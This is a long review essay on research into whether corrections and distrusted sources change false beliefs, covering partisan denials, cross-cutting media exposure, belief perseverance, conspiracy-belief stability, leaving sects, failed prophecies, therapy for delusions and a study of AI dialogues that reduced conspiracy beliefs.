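Denials that go against a source's interests should be rarer and more convincing than denials that serve them. In 2009, opponents of President Obama's health reforms spread a rumour that old people would have to discuss euthanasia with government officials. To use invented figures, suppose a Democratic politician would deny this 95% of the time if it were false and 80% of the time if it were true. The denial should then lower a listener's belief in the rumour only from 50% to 46%. A Republican has little reason to defend Obama, and might deny the rumour 20% of the time if it were false and 2% of the time if it were true. That denial should lower the listener's belief from 50% to 9%.

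Berinsky (2015) tested this idea in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*. In May 2010 he surveyed 1,701 American adults. A control group read no story, and the rest read a news story containing the rumour. In some versions, the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older people, contradicted it. Other versions added a denial by a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman, both of whom had helped write the provisions the rumour was about. Berinsky focused on the 55% of participants who passed two attention checks, since a careless reader could easily miss who was speaking.

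| Story | Rejected the rumour, all participants | Rejected the rumour, careful readers | Supported the reforms, careful readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 57% | 51% |
| Rumour only | 45% | 46% | 42% |
| With non-partisan correction | 57% | 60% | 46% |
| With Republican denial added | 58% | 69% | 48% |
| With Democratic denial added | 54% | 60% | 37% |

Among careful readers, the Republican senator's denial worked best, for both Democrats and Republicans. This suggests that people were responding to how surprising the denial was, and not just siding with their own party. But its nine-point advantage over the other two corrections was not statistically significant, and it almost disappeared in the full sample. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that corrections worked than that the senator was the best person to deliver them. About a week later, even his denial had lost some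 of its effect.

Support for the reforms was lowest among careful readers who saw the Democrat's denial, but not significantly lower than among people who had read only the rumour. If distrust of the source had reduced support, the drop should have appeared among Republicans, who had the most reason to distrust a Democrat, but Berinsky found no such drop among them.

### Does correcting people cost a source their trust?

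If people thought worse of anyone who contradicted them, Ruth might trust the agency less after each correction, and its next correction would work less well. *Whose Pants Are on Fire?* (Stein and Meyersohn, 2024) compared people's responses to journalists who found a claim false with their responses to those who found one true. In one study, participants read a real fact-check about politics or economics. In the other, they read a report on a marketing claim, such as that a brand's cooking tips would save time (Nieman Lab, 2024). In both studies, participants trusted journalists who corrected claims less than those who confirmed them. They more often suspected the correcting journalists of lying or having ulterior motives, and wanted more evidence from them.

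It can be reasonable to trust a journalist less when she corrects a claim than when she confirms it. If she confirms it, two sources agree, which is a point in favour of both, but if she contradicts it, one of them must be wrong and the reader may not know which. This would not explain why people also distrusted journalists who corrected claims that readers already suspected were false. Stein and Meyersohn think corrections break people's expectation that others will avoid being negative.

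The result is a difference in trust between correcting and confirming, so part of it could be trust that the confirmers gained. It may also not apply to claims that people firmly reject. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* quotes Stein as assuming that people don't mind seeing someone debunk what they already strongly believe is untrue. The crime experiment by Nyhan and colleagues is better evidence that a correction can lower trust. In it, Trump's supporters trusted official crime figures slightly less after a correction that used those figures.

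Lost trust may also return. In the experiment with Democrats and Republicans, people lowered their ratings of the accusing prosecutor when the accusation conflicted with their political views. After the second prosecutor denied the accusation, those ratings went back to where they had been.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when people spend weeks with a source they have reason to distrust. They found 763 regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, who were willing to watch something else for at least an hour a week. On average these viewers were 54 years old and watched 14 hours of Fox a week, and over 90% were Republicans. From the end of August 2020, during the presidential campaign, Broockman and Kalla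 paid 304 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch the rival channel CNN instead, and used weekly quizzes to check that they did. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks.

President Trump had spent years attacking CNN, but its coverage still changed what these Fox News viewers believed. *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2022) reports that they were 10 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to think Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot, and 13 points less likely to expect Black Lives Matter activists to shoot many more police if Biden won. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) adds that they were less likely to believe Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes. They also had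 a lower opinion of Trump and other Republican politicians. Their party loyalty and their general attitudes to race, policing and climate change did not change.

They became more likely to agree that Fox would not cover a mistake by Trump, and they liked Fox less, but they did not like CNN any more than before. This shows that people can learn from a source without liking it more. It also makes it less likely that they were telling the researchers what they thought they wanted to hear, since praising CNN would have been an obvious way to do that.

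Much of what the viewers learned was new to them. During those weeks Fox concentrated on race and protests, and CNN on the pandemic and voting. Broockman and Kalla call this partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel leaves out facts awkward for its side. In Nguyen's terms, these viewers were at least partly in an epistemic bubble, not only an echo chamber. The experiment probably missed the most distrustful viewers, though, because they would have refused to watch CNN.

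The changes were still clear three days after the payments stopped. Two months later, most of the viewers had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions. Broockman and Kalla think a favourite channel keeps renewing its viewers' loyalties. Distrust may therefore protect beliefs more by keeping people from listening to the other side than by making them reject what they hear. In a second paper on American television, Broockman and Kalla (2025) found that relatively few party loyalists who watch their own side's channel also watch the other side's.

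Other experiments have had mixed results on whether exposure can repair trust. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, argue that people's hostility to the other party's media rests on inaccurate stereotypes about outlets they rarely see, and that exposure can reduce it. In a week-long experiment, *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022), exposure led Democrats to see Fox as less unfair but did not change Republicans' minds about the liberal channel MSNBC, much as the Fox viewers did not come to like CNN.

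### Do distrusted sources persuade less, not at all, or in reverse?

Writers on misinformation often fail to distinguish three claims about distrusted sources: that they persuade less than trusted ones, that they don't persuade at all, and that they push people further from the view they argue for. The evidence for the first is good, though not uniform. Guillory and Geraci, Hey and colleagues, and Sanna and Lagnado all found this effect, while Ecker and Antonio found it in one of two experiments.

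Distrust of the source does not generally stop a correction from working. CNN changed the beliefs of committed Fox viewers, and the correction of Trump's claims about crime still worked after his campaign chairman had told people not to trust the FBI. In both cases people received facts and figures, which are harder to dismiss than a stranger's word. Some experiments suggest that corrections from distrusted sources have no effect, but mainly when the source gives a bare denial and has an obvious motive or a bad record. Even then, a study of 53 students could miss a small effect.

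The evidence that distrusted sources push people away is weak. The clearest hint in the source experiments is the rise from 4.9 to 5.9 in Ecker and Antonio's second experiment. That rise was only just significant, went against their expectations and was not matched in their first experiment. Ecker and Antonio also cite work by Cook and Lewandowsky in which low credibility made corrections counterproductive. The calculations about Ruth and the health agency show that this can happen to someone who thinks a source is more likely to be wrong than right, but few people may think that about any source. The Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues is the best evidence for repulsion. It conflicts with the CNN result, perhaps because people who watched CNN got many hours of news and not just opponents' opinions.

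### Distrust of one source and distrust of all outsiders

Most of these experiments use a job title or a short description to create distrust of one person on one subject. Hey and colleagues used thirty words to present a blogger as unreliable. Ruth's distrust has built up over years and may cover doctors, health agencies, newspapers and universities. The strong claim about closed belief systems is about this kind of distrust, where members wouldn't take a correction from anyone outside the group seriously.

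Doubts about one source do not automatically spread to others like it. Sanna and colleagues found no sign that people who distrusted the accusing prosecutor came to distrust prosecutors in general. Vidal-Perez and Dolan's results come closer to supporting the strong claim. Their participants learned which sources gave biased feedback and mostly adjusted for the bias, but after dealing with biased sources, they tended to see unbiased ones as biased too. If the same thing happens with news, a few dishonest sources could damage the credibility of honest ones. But the experiment was a laboratory learning task, so it cannot show that people come to distrust a whole profession this way.

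People can also learn to trust the other side when they can check its answers. In *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), partisans began with a bias towards their own party's sources, but came to trust accurate sources from either party after feedback on who was right. They learned less well when a source's reliability was uncertain. In *Mechanisms of mistrust* (2025), people could sometimes tell lying sources from helpful ones even with uncertain feedback, but needed clear feedback to learn which way a news provider leaned. But in *Evidence resistance in polarized information environments*, fact-checks changed people's beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule would require, while changing their trust in the sources less easily, especially when the sources had party labels. Ruth rarely gets feedback as clear as in these experiments, because she can't look up the right answer after each claim about a vaccine.

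Ruth might accept a correction from an insider despite her distrust of outsiders, as some Republicans did from a Republican senator in Berinsky's experiment. The insider could be the midwife who first warned her about the vaccine and has since changed her mind. But Ruth might decide that someone had bribed or threatened the midwife, and treat her as an outsider as soon as she spoke. Berinsky's experiment can't show how often this happens, because his readers had little attachment to the senator and no group to tell them that he had changed sides.

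## How long do false beliefs outlast correction?

Experiments have found that false beliefs can resist correction in two ways. A correction may remove only part of the belief, or it may work at first and then wear off. The part that remains is small on average in laboratory studies, at least for stories the researchers invented. Corrections about real disputes have weaker effects and often wear off within weeks, partly because people keep hearing the false claim.

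### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

It is usually hard to say how far someone like Ruth should change her mind after a correction. Psychologists avoided this problem by giving people worthless evidence and then telling them it was worthless, so that their beliefs should return to where they started.

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, with 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates, in which participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told each participant that she had done well or badly, which they had decided at random. They later explained this to some of the participants, who understood and accepted it. Even so, among these participants, those who had been told they did well still rated their ability more highly, and expected to do better in future, than those who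 had been told they did badly. In the second experiment, observers who overheard both the false score and the explanation also kept their first impressions of the participants.

This is belief perseverance, in which a belief outlasts the evidence that produced it. One likely reason is that people come up with their own explanations for the evidence. A student told she is good at the task may remember how quickly she once noticed that a friend was unhappy. That memory can still support her belief after the experimenter retracts the score.

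In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross tested this idea on Stanford students. Each student read a booklet about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. In half the booklets the successful man took more risks, and in the other half he was more cautious. Some students then wrote an explanation of the pattern, for instance that a brave firefighter saves people while a timid one stands by. Finally, the experimenters told the students that they had invented both men and did not know whether risk-taking helped.

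The students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in new situations. Among students who never learned that the story was made up, the gap between the estimates from its two versions was 81 percentage points. Among those who did learn this, the gap was 68 points if they had written an explanation and 36 points if they had not. Each group had only ten students, so the figures are rough, but the effect of writing an explanation was statistically significant. One student told the experimenters that their study would fail because nobody could believe the opposite pattern.

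Anderson and his co-authors accept that it can be reasonable to keep a belief after it has been corrected. An invented case might draw someone's attention to a real consideration, and perhaps brave firefighters do save more people. But students who read the other version found it just as easy to explain why caution matters. To allow for this, a student would have to ask what she would have written after reading the other booklet.

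Ross and colleagues found that participants' false impressions of themselves generally disappeared when the debriefing included a description of belief perseverance itself. An ordinary retraction is less effective. *Enhancing misinformation correction* reports an experiment in which 876 people gave their opinion on an issue, read misinformation about it, and then read a retraction. Their average opinion rose from 4.08 to 4.82 after the misinformation and fell only to 4.62 after the retraction, so about three quarters of the change remained. Ruth has also had years to think of reasons why a vaccine might be harmful, and would still have them if the study that first alarmed her turned out to be a fraud.

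### The warehouse fire

In the closely related continued influence effect, people keep reasoning from a claim after the claim itself has been withdrawn. The standard experiment uses a story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert (1993) gave 61 students a version in which a short circuit started the fire near a closet that reportedly held oil paint and gas cylinders. Firefighters met oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Some students then read a police message saying that the closet had been empty.

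Afterwards the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. Those who had read the correction gave an average of 3.4 answers that fitted the paint and gas, even though 80% of them remembered the correction. The average was 3.9 among students who had read no correction. Another group read only that a shop across the street sold paint and gas, and gave 1.1 such answers. The effect therefore depended on paint being part of the explanation of the fire, not just on students having it in mind.

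This fits the model-updating account of the effect, which the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow proposed in 1988 alongside the first experiments on it. On this account, readers build a mental model of what happened, and removing the paint leaves the smoke and explosions without a cause. Many would rather keep a discredited cause than have none. If so, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause, and a second experiment with 81 students supports this. Students who read only that the closet was empty gave an average of 4.1 answers involving paint and gas, almost as many as students who read no correction. The average was 2.6 for students who also read that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson, and 2.1 for students who read about the rags but never about the paint. Similarly, a mother whose child had a seizure the day after a vaccination may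 find it easier to stop blaming the vaccine if a doctor can tell her what did cause it.

On the rival account, retrieval failure, people store both the claim and its correction. The claim comes to mind automatically, but recalling the correction takes effort that people sometimes don't make. Johnson and Seifert's students mostly remembered the correction when asked about it, but they may not have thought of it while trying to explain the smoke.

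The experiment with dead fish and a drug company, in which readers learned early or late how reliable each speaker was, tests the model-updating and retrieval-failure accounts more directly. Hey and colleagues asked readers to interpret the story immediately after the accusation and again after the denial. When readers learned the speakers' records early, their interpretation after the denial accounted for all of the accuser's effect on their final beliefs and part of the denier's. Readers who learned the records late could still have used them when recalling the story, but didn't. Both results favour model updating over retrieval failure alone, though a few other results fitted neither account well. Retrieval may still play a part. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, readers who saw an explicit reminder of a retracted claim relied on it less and recalled the retraction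 better.

The warehouse fire study may make people look less reasonable than they are. Explosions and toxic fumes are evidence of something explosive and toxic, so a reader who learns that one closet was empty could sensibly suspect there was paint elsewhere in the building. When Johnson and Seifert asked their first group of students directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% blamed the paint and gas. The discredited claim affected their guesses about details much more than their opinion of the cause.

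### How much usually remains?

The leftover influence is small when averaged over many experiments. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a remaining effect of r = 0.05, where 0 would mean that corrections removed all of the influence. Roughly, the average person who read a false claim and its correction leaned towards the claim more strongly than 54% of people who had never read it, when no effect would give 50%. The result was only just statistically significant. More influence remained when people had heard the claim several times, when it came from a credible source, and when the correction came late, all of which are true of Ruth.

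The effect does not appear in every study. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read an accusation against someone and then a retraction. The accusation did a lot of damage at first, but only one experiment found any lasting harm after the retraction, and that harm was slight.

Invented stories are a mild test, though, because nobody has firm prior views about a fictional warehouse. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) compared corrections of misinformation that researchers had made up with corrections of real-world misinformation. The average effect was r = 0.48 for invented misinformation and 0.14 for real misinformation. By the same rough translation, the average person who read a correction believed an invented claim less strongly than 86% of uncorrected people did. For real claims, the figure was only 61%.

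To compare this with Ruth's test of resistance, suppose that people's confidence in a real claim typically varies by about 25 percentage points around the average. An average correction would then lower confidence by about 7 points, taking someone like Ruth from 90% to 83%. That is a real change, but it is much closer to the 88% that would make her resistant than to the 60% that would not. Researchers still disagree about the average effect for scientific claims. In a comment on a meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, Butler and colleagues argue that corrections work. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied.

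### Corrections that wear off

Most of these experiments ended within the hour. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who had looked for backfires on 52 issues and found none, then tested how long corrections last. George Washington University's *New International Study Shows Fact Checks Significantly Reduce Belief in Misinformation* describes how they tested 22 fact-checks in September and October 2020 with local fact-checking organisations in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

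Fact-checks about COVID-19 did worse. John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and others ran experiments in the United States, Britain and Canada, and surveyed the Americans and Britons several times. Some participants read four fact-checks in the second survey, the third or both, of claims such as that antibiotics cure COVID-19 or that China had made the virus as a weapon. The rest read unrelated articles. Immediately after reading the fact-checks, Americans rated the false claims about 30% less accurate than the comparison group did, and Britons about 45% less. The improvement was often greatest among the most misinformed people, the opposite of what one would expect if firm believers were the most resistant.

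By the next survey, weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. Based on their figures, at most about a quarter of the American effect and a third of the British one could have remained. Reading the fact-checks in two surveys did not make the effect last longer. In Dartmouth's *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters* (2022), Nyhan concludes that people need repeated debunking to keep them from returning to their earlier beliefs.

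The two projects' results differ even for Britain, where both worked, possibly because of the subjects they covered. Scimex's *Fact-checking can immediately change false beliefs about COVID-19, but only briefly* reports the researchers' suggestion that the volume of news and misinformation about COVID-19 may have drowned out their fact-checks. Fact-checks on subjects with less coverage would have less competition. The effects of political messages also often fade quickly, whether the messages are true or false, so fading alone does not show that false beliefs have any special ability to recover.

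### Why falsehoods last for years

In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. After an experiment on beliefs about Saddam's weapons gave the backfire effect its name, many journalists used the effect to explain such figures. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, rejects this use of his own work. He argues that corrections help but seldom reach the people who need them, and that their effects fade while trusted politicians and media outlets keep repeating the claim.

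Corrections often miss their audience. Researchers tracked which websites Americans visited in the weeks before the 2016 election. Of the people who read an article that fact-checkers had examined on an untrustworthy site, only 3% also read the fact-check.

Nyhan's best example of a correction's effect fading is the myth that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. In April 2011, Obama published his full birth certificate. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the country rose at once but was back to its earlier level by 2012, even though few political myths are ever contradicted by such decisive evidence. Donald Trump, the myth's best-known promoter, disowned it in autumn 2016, which also seems to have reduced belief in it. Both episodes fit Nyhan's account, but they are weak evidence for it because there is no comparison group of Americans who missed the news, and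 a presidential campaign changes many things at once.

Some of these answers might be insincere. A Republican who dislikes Obama might tell a pollster that Obama was born in Kenya just to express that dislike. Researchers have tested this by paying people for correct answers. The payments reduce false answers only modestly on prominent disputes, so Nyhan thinks most people mean what they say.

*Inattention and Differential Exposure*, a later study by Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, examined Americans' web browsing around the 2020 and 2022 elections for articles about electoral fraud. About half of Americans visited none. Most Trump supporters who visited any saw more articles that questioned the fraud claims than articles that did not. But they saw a larger share of unquestioning articles than Biden supporters did, even after reading a sceptical one. This supports Nyhan's view that corrections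 reach few people and then face competition. The browsing records leave out television and the text of social media posts, though, so Trump's supporters may have heard the claims far more often than the records show.

### Relapse or self-maintenance?

Suppose a good leaflet about the vaccine lowers Ruth's confidence that it is harmful from 90% to 75%, but a month later she is back at 90%. If friends sent her three new stories about injured children during that month, she responded to new evidence, though bad evidence, and might have stayed at 75% without it. If she heard nothing more about vaccines but talked herself back into it, perhaps by deciding that a drug company had paid for the leaflet, then her belief maintained itself. She might also have forgotten the leaflet but remembered her older reasons.

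All three would look the same in a survey, but a self-sealing belief system explains only the case where Ruth talks herself back into the belief. If friends keep renewing her belief, hearing less from them might help her recover, but it would not help if she can restore the belief alone.

An experiment could separate these explanations by correcting everyone and then choosing at random who meets the false claim again. According to Lavigne and colleagues, earlier research has shown that reading congenial articles after a correction can undermine its effect. The Fox News viewers whom researchers paid to watch CNN also returned to their old opinions after most of them returned to Fox. Renewed exposure is therefore proven to cause relapse, and it plausibly does so in everyday life. The belief may also play a part, because people can seek out the exposure that sustains it. Those viewers chose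 to return to Fox, and Ruth chooses many of her friends.

### Following the same people

Conspiracy theories can lose most of their followers over several decades. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* compares old American polls with new ones. In 1991, 43% of Americans thought that Ronald Reagan's campaign had struck a deal with Iran to delay the release of American hostages until after the 1980 election. By 2021, only 12% did. This was the largest fall in the comparison, and other theories held steady or gained support. But each poll questioned different people, so the fall may not mean that believers changed their minds. Many may have died still believing the story, and younger Americans may never have heard of it.

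To find out whether individuals change their beliefs, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. For *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories—but not often* (2024), Williams, Ling and colleagues surveyed 498 Australians and New Zealanders in March 2021 and invited them back every month until September. Participants rated ten conspiracy theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One theory, almost exactly Ruth's, was that vaccines are harmful and that governments and drug companies are covering this up.

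Participants' average scores across the ten theories hardly changed, typically varying by only 0.16 points from month to month. The differences between people were more than four times as large, and lasting differences between people accounted for about 91% of all the variation in scores. One might have expected more change in the middle of a pandemic, with lockdowns and a new vaccine. Earlier studies found somewhat less stability. The share of variation from lasting differences was 75% in a study that followed people for a year, and 83% in a four-month study of vaccine conspiracy beliefs among 500 Australians.

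For each theory, a small minority of people started out disagreeing or undecided and ended up agreeing. Williams and his co-authors call these people converts, and call those who went the other way apostates. The two groups were about the same size for each theory, so average belief barely changed.

Average belief in the vaccine theory can hide many individual changes of mind. Agreement rose from 5.8% of participants in March to 8.8% in September, but the number of believers was about 29 both times. The percentage rose because a third of the sample had dropped out, and believers in conspiracy theories were somewhat more likely to stay. The 29 believers in September were not necessarily the same people as in March. If ten believers had given up the theory and ten other people had adopted it, the total would have stayed the same and about 96% of the original sample would not have changed sides,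 but a third of the believers would have changed their minds.

The overall stability figure is therefore a poor guide to people like Ruth, because it mostly describes sceptics who remained sceptics. Participants with higher belief scores varied more from month to month, partly because someone who strongly disagrees with everything can move in only one direction. Some people who seemed to abandon a belief may also have wavered between "somewhat agree" and "neither agree nor disagree" without really changing their minds.

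Only a few participants strongly believed several of the theories, and the sample was young, educated and mostly liberal or moderate. All the theories had been circulating for some time, so most people had probably already made up their minds. Six months is also short compared with the years some people spend in a closed group. A better study of resistance would start with several hundred firm believers and record what they read, whom they talked to and whether they changed their minds.

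## Do people leave closed belief systems, and what helps them out?

In surveys of the general public, a few conspiracy believers change their minds within months. But the claim that belief systems are irreversible is about people with more entrenched beliefs, such as members of sects, psychiatric patients with delusions, and conspiracy theorists whose worldview centers on a plot. Many of these people also stop believing, though it is harder to say what helps them and how many never stop.

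### Leaving the Unification Church

In the 1970s many parents believed that the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, was brainwashing their children. Its converts, known as Moonies, often gave up their jobs or studies to live in its centres. The British sociologist Eileen Barker, who studied them for years, recalls that it took about two years to get access on her own terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of the British members (Barker, 2011). She interviewed a random sample of those members, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the centres for days or weeks at a time.

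Her book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984) also followed about 1,000 people who had gone to a residential workshop in 1979. According to The Spectator's review (1984), she found that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Other accounts put the joiners at 8%. With either figure, at least half of those who joined had left within two years, and Barker found that most of them left voluntarily.

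Rather than wait for their children to leave, some parents hired "deprogrammers", who held the convert, sometimes by force, and argued against the group's teachings. In a 1984 questionnaire, 94 parents who read a newsletter critical of cults reported that 37% of forced deprogrammings ended with the convert returning to the group, at least for a time, and that about a quarter of those who returned later left on their own. Since so many converts leave without deprogramming, it may have contributed little to the successes.

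Barker's figures are strong evidence against the idea that a weekend with a skilful sect can capture almost anyone for good. They are weaker evidence about firm believers, because someone who leaves after a fortnight was hardly trapped, and a member who tires of selling flowers in the street can leave and still think Moon is the Messiah. Other groups may also be harder to leave. In a survey of former members, mostly from the Unification Church, people had spent an average of 2.7 years in their group. The average was 6.7 years in a later survey of former members from a wider range of groups. Both surveys necessarily excluded people who were still members.

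In the worst case, people have no chance to leave. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviews research on sects since the 1978 mass suicide and murder of Jim Jones's followers at Jonestown, Guyana, in which more than 900 people died. A few members had set out to leave with a visiting American congressman that day, so even there some had stopped believing, or at least wanted to go home. Armed guards and the surrounding jungle can keep people in a group whatever they believe.

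### After a failed prophecy

The most famous evidence that believers cannot be persuaded comes from a study of the group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who thought she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

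No saucer came. According to the psychologists' book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Martin received a new message early on the 21st, saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Her followers, who had been turning reporters away, now rang the newspapers themselves. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, Festinger's term for the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. A man who has given up his job for a prophecy can hardly bear to admit that it was false, but he will feel better if he can persuade others that it was true. The psychologists expected this response only from people who had committed themselves heavily and had fellow believers around them.

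Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compares the book with Festinger's papers, some of which had only recently been unsealed. The papers show that the group was recruiting well before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and leading follower of Martin, had published her warnings in a magazine and lost his job for promoting her teachings to students. The psychologists' own notes describe him and others working hard to convert five visiting teenagers. The calls to the newspapers were therefore not the sudden change the theory required.

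The psychologists also influenced what they were observing. Members believed that Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, had a special spiritual rank. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had sacrificed too much to let himself doubt: "I've cut every bridge. I've turned my back on the world." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts had gone. Martin brightened, started writing, and produced the message about the light.

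Kelly argues that the belief then quickly collapsed. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. The group broke up, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy or the message that replaced it. Kelly calls this recanting, which is a little generous, because saying you never expected a physical rescue can also be a way to avoid admitting you were wrong. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly accepts that members kept up the belief for some days, and that Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space for as long as anyone has traced them.

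This leaves evidence of a familiar kind of resistance, in which people drop a prediction but keep the larger belief behind it, and almost no support for the claim that failure strengthened the members' faith. Nobody measured their confidence before and after the failure, and the main sign that it had grown was recruiting, which they had been doing all along.

Studies of other groups do not support the claim either. In the early 1960s Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied Pentecostals who had waited underground for a nuclear disaster. Their faith seems to have survived, but they did not start recruiting. Kelly also cites a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm after its prophecy failed, and two studies in which Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after theirs failed.

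Many scholars of religion nevertheless hold that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, attributes this view to survivorship bias, since a sect that dissolves in a week leaves little to study. He finds that groups most often collapse, although those that base a prophecy on accepted scripture do better than those that rely on a leader's own revelations. An influential 1985 review named five groups as survivors, but according to Kelly, two of them fell apart at once and a third lost many members. But a group can dissolve while its members keep their beliefs, as Martin's partly did.

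### Therapy for delusions

Psychiatrists have traditionally defined a delusion as a belief that stays fixed whatever the evidence, so delusions ought to be the best example of an irreversible belief. Cognitive behavioural therapy is one of the standard treatments, usually alongside medication. The therapist avoids telling patients that they are wrong. A man who believes that his neighbours mean to attack him might go out only at night with his hood up, and every safe return seems to show that the precautions worked. He and the therapist might plan a short walk in daylight without the hood to find out what happens without those precautions.

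On average, this helps a little. Researchers measure the benefit in standard deviations, a unit based on how much patients vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Mark van der Gaag and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 on delusions. Stephanie Mehl and colleagues (2015) found an effect of 0.27 compared with usual care, and the benefit was about the same nearly a year later. Neither team found a reliable advantage over other psychological treatments, so part of the benefit may come from regular attention from a sympathetic person.

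Sameer Jauhar and colleagues (2014) were more sceptical. They examined trials of the therapy for schizophrenia and found an average effect size of 0.25 on hallucinations and delusions together. But the effect was 0.57 in trials where the raters knew who had received the therapy and 0.08 in trials where they didn't. Defenders replied that the average was misleading because it combined very different therapies, many of which were not designed to change delusions in particular.

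A later trial by Daniel Freeman and colleagues (2021) addresses both criticisms. It included 130 patients whose delusions of persecution had persisted despite treatment, and the raters did not know which treatment each patient had received. Half had a therapy designed to help them relearn that they were safe. The other half spent a similar amount of time with a therapist who befriended them and talked about neutral subjects. Conviction fell in both groups, but it fell 10.7 points more, on a 100-point scale, with the therapy. Freeman and colleagues report an effect size of 0.86, which is large partly because every patient had to be at least 60% convinced to take part, so their scores started close together. An 11-point difference is still worthwhile for people whom years of treatment had not helped.

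Delusions are unlike Ruth's belief in one important way. Most patients hold theirs alone, while she has friends who agree with her.

### Conversations with an AI

Printed corrections usually give every reader the same argument. Ruth might be worried by a story about a cousin's allergic reaction but get a leaflet about seizures. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that this was why corrections of conspiracy theories had worked so poorly. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, summarised the theory in a sentence. Participants then rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and only those who rated it above 50 counted as believers.

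The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of them to discuss the theory with the model, which had been given their reasons and told to persuade them that they were wrong. The rest talked to it about something else, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Each person sent the model three messages over about eight minutes. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first study, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, or about a fifth of its starting level. Among those who had argued with the AI, 27% ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. A second, larger study found a difference of 12.3 points. The researchers contacted people from the first study again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded. Even if everyone who didn't reply had returned to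 their original belief, a difference of 12.7 points would remain. An effect that lasts this long is unusual, since the fact-checks on COVID-19 lost most of theirs in a few weeks.

If Ruth lost 17 points, she would go from 90% to 73%. That is far more than a resistant person would move, but she would still think the vaccine was harmful. Nearly three quarters of participants likewise remained above the midpoint. Ruth might also be harder to persuade than most. Among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 points on average, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 11.4. It fell by 9.1 points among people who believed nearly every conspiracy theory on a list of fifteen. The conversation was less effective for people with little trust in institutions or AI, but even those with minimal trust in AI became less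 convinced.

In the first study, average belief in other well-known conspiracy theories also fell by about three points, although the AI had not discussed them. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI as true and the other as misleading. The conversation did not clearly lower belief among participants who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments, but they made up only about 1% of participants.

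In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the article. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September cover 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190. The drop in belief is still about 20% and lasts two months, though individual figures from the original article may have changed slightly. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

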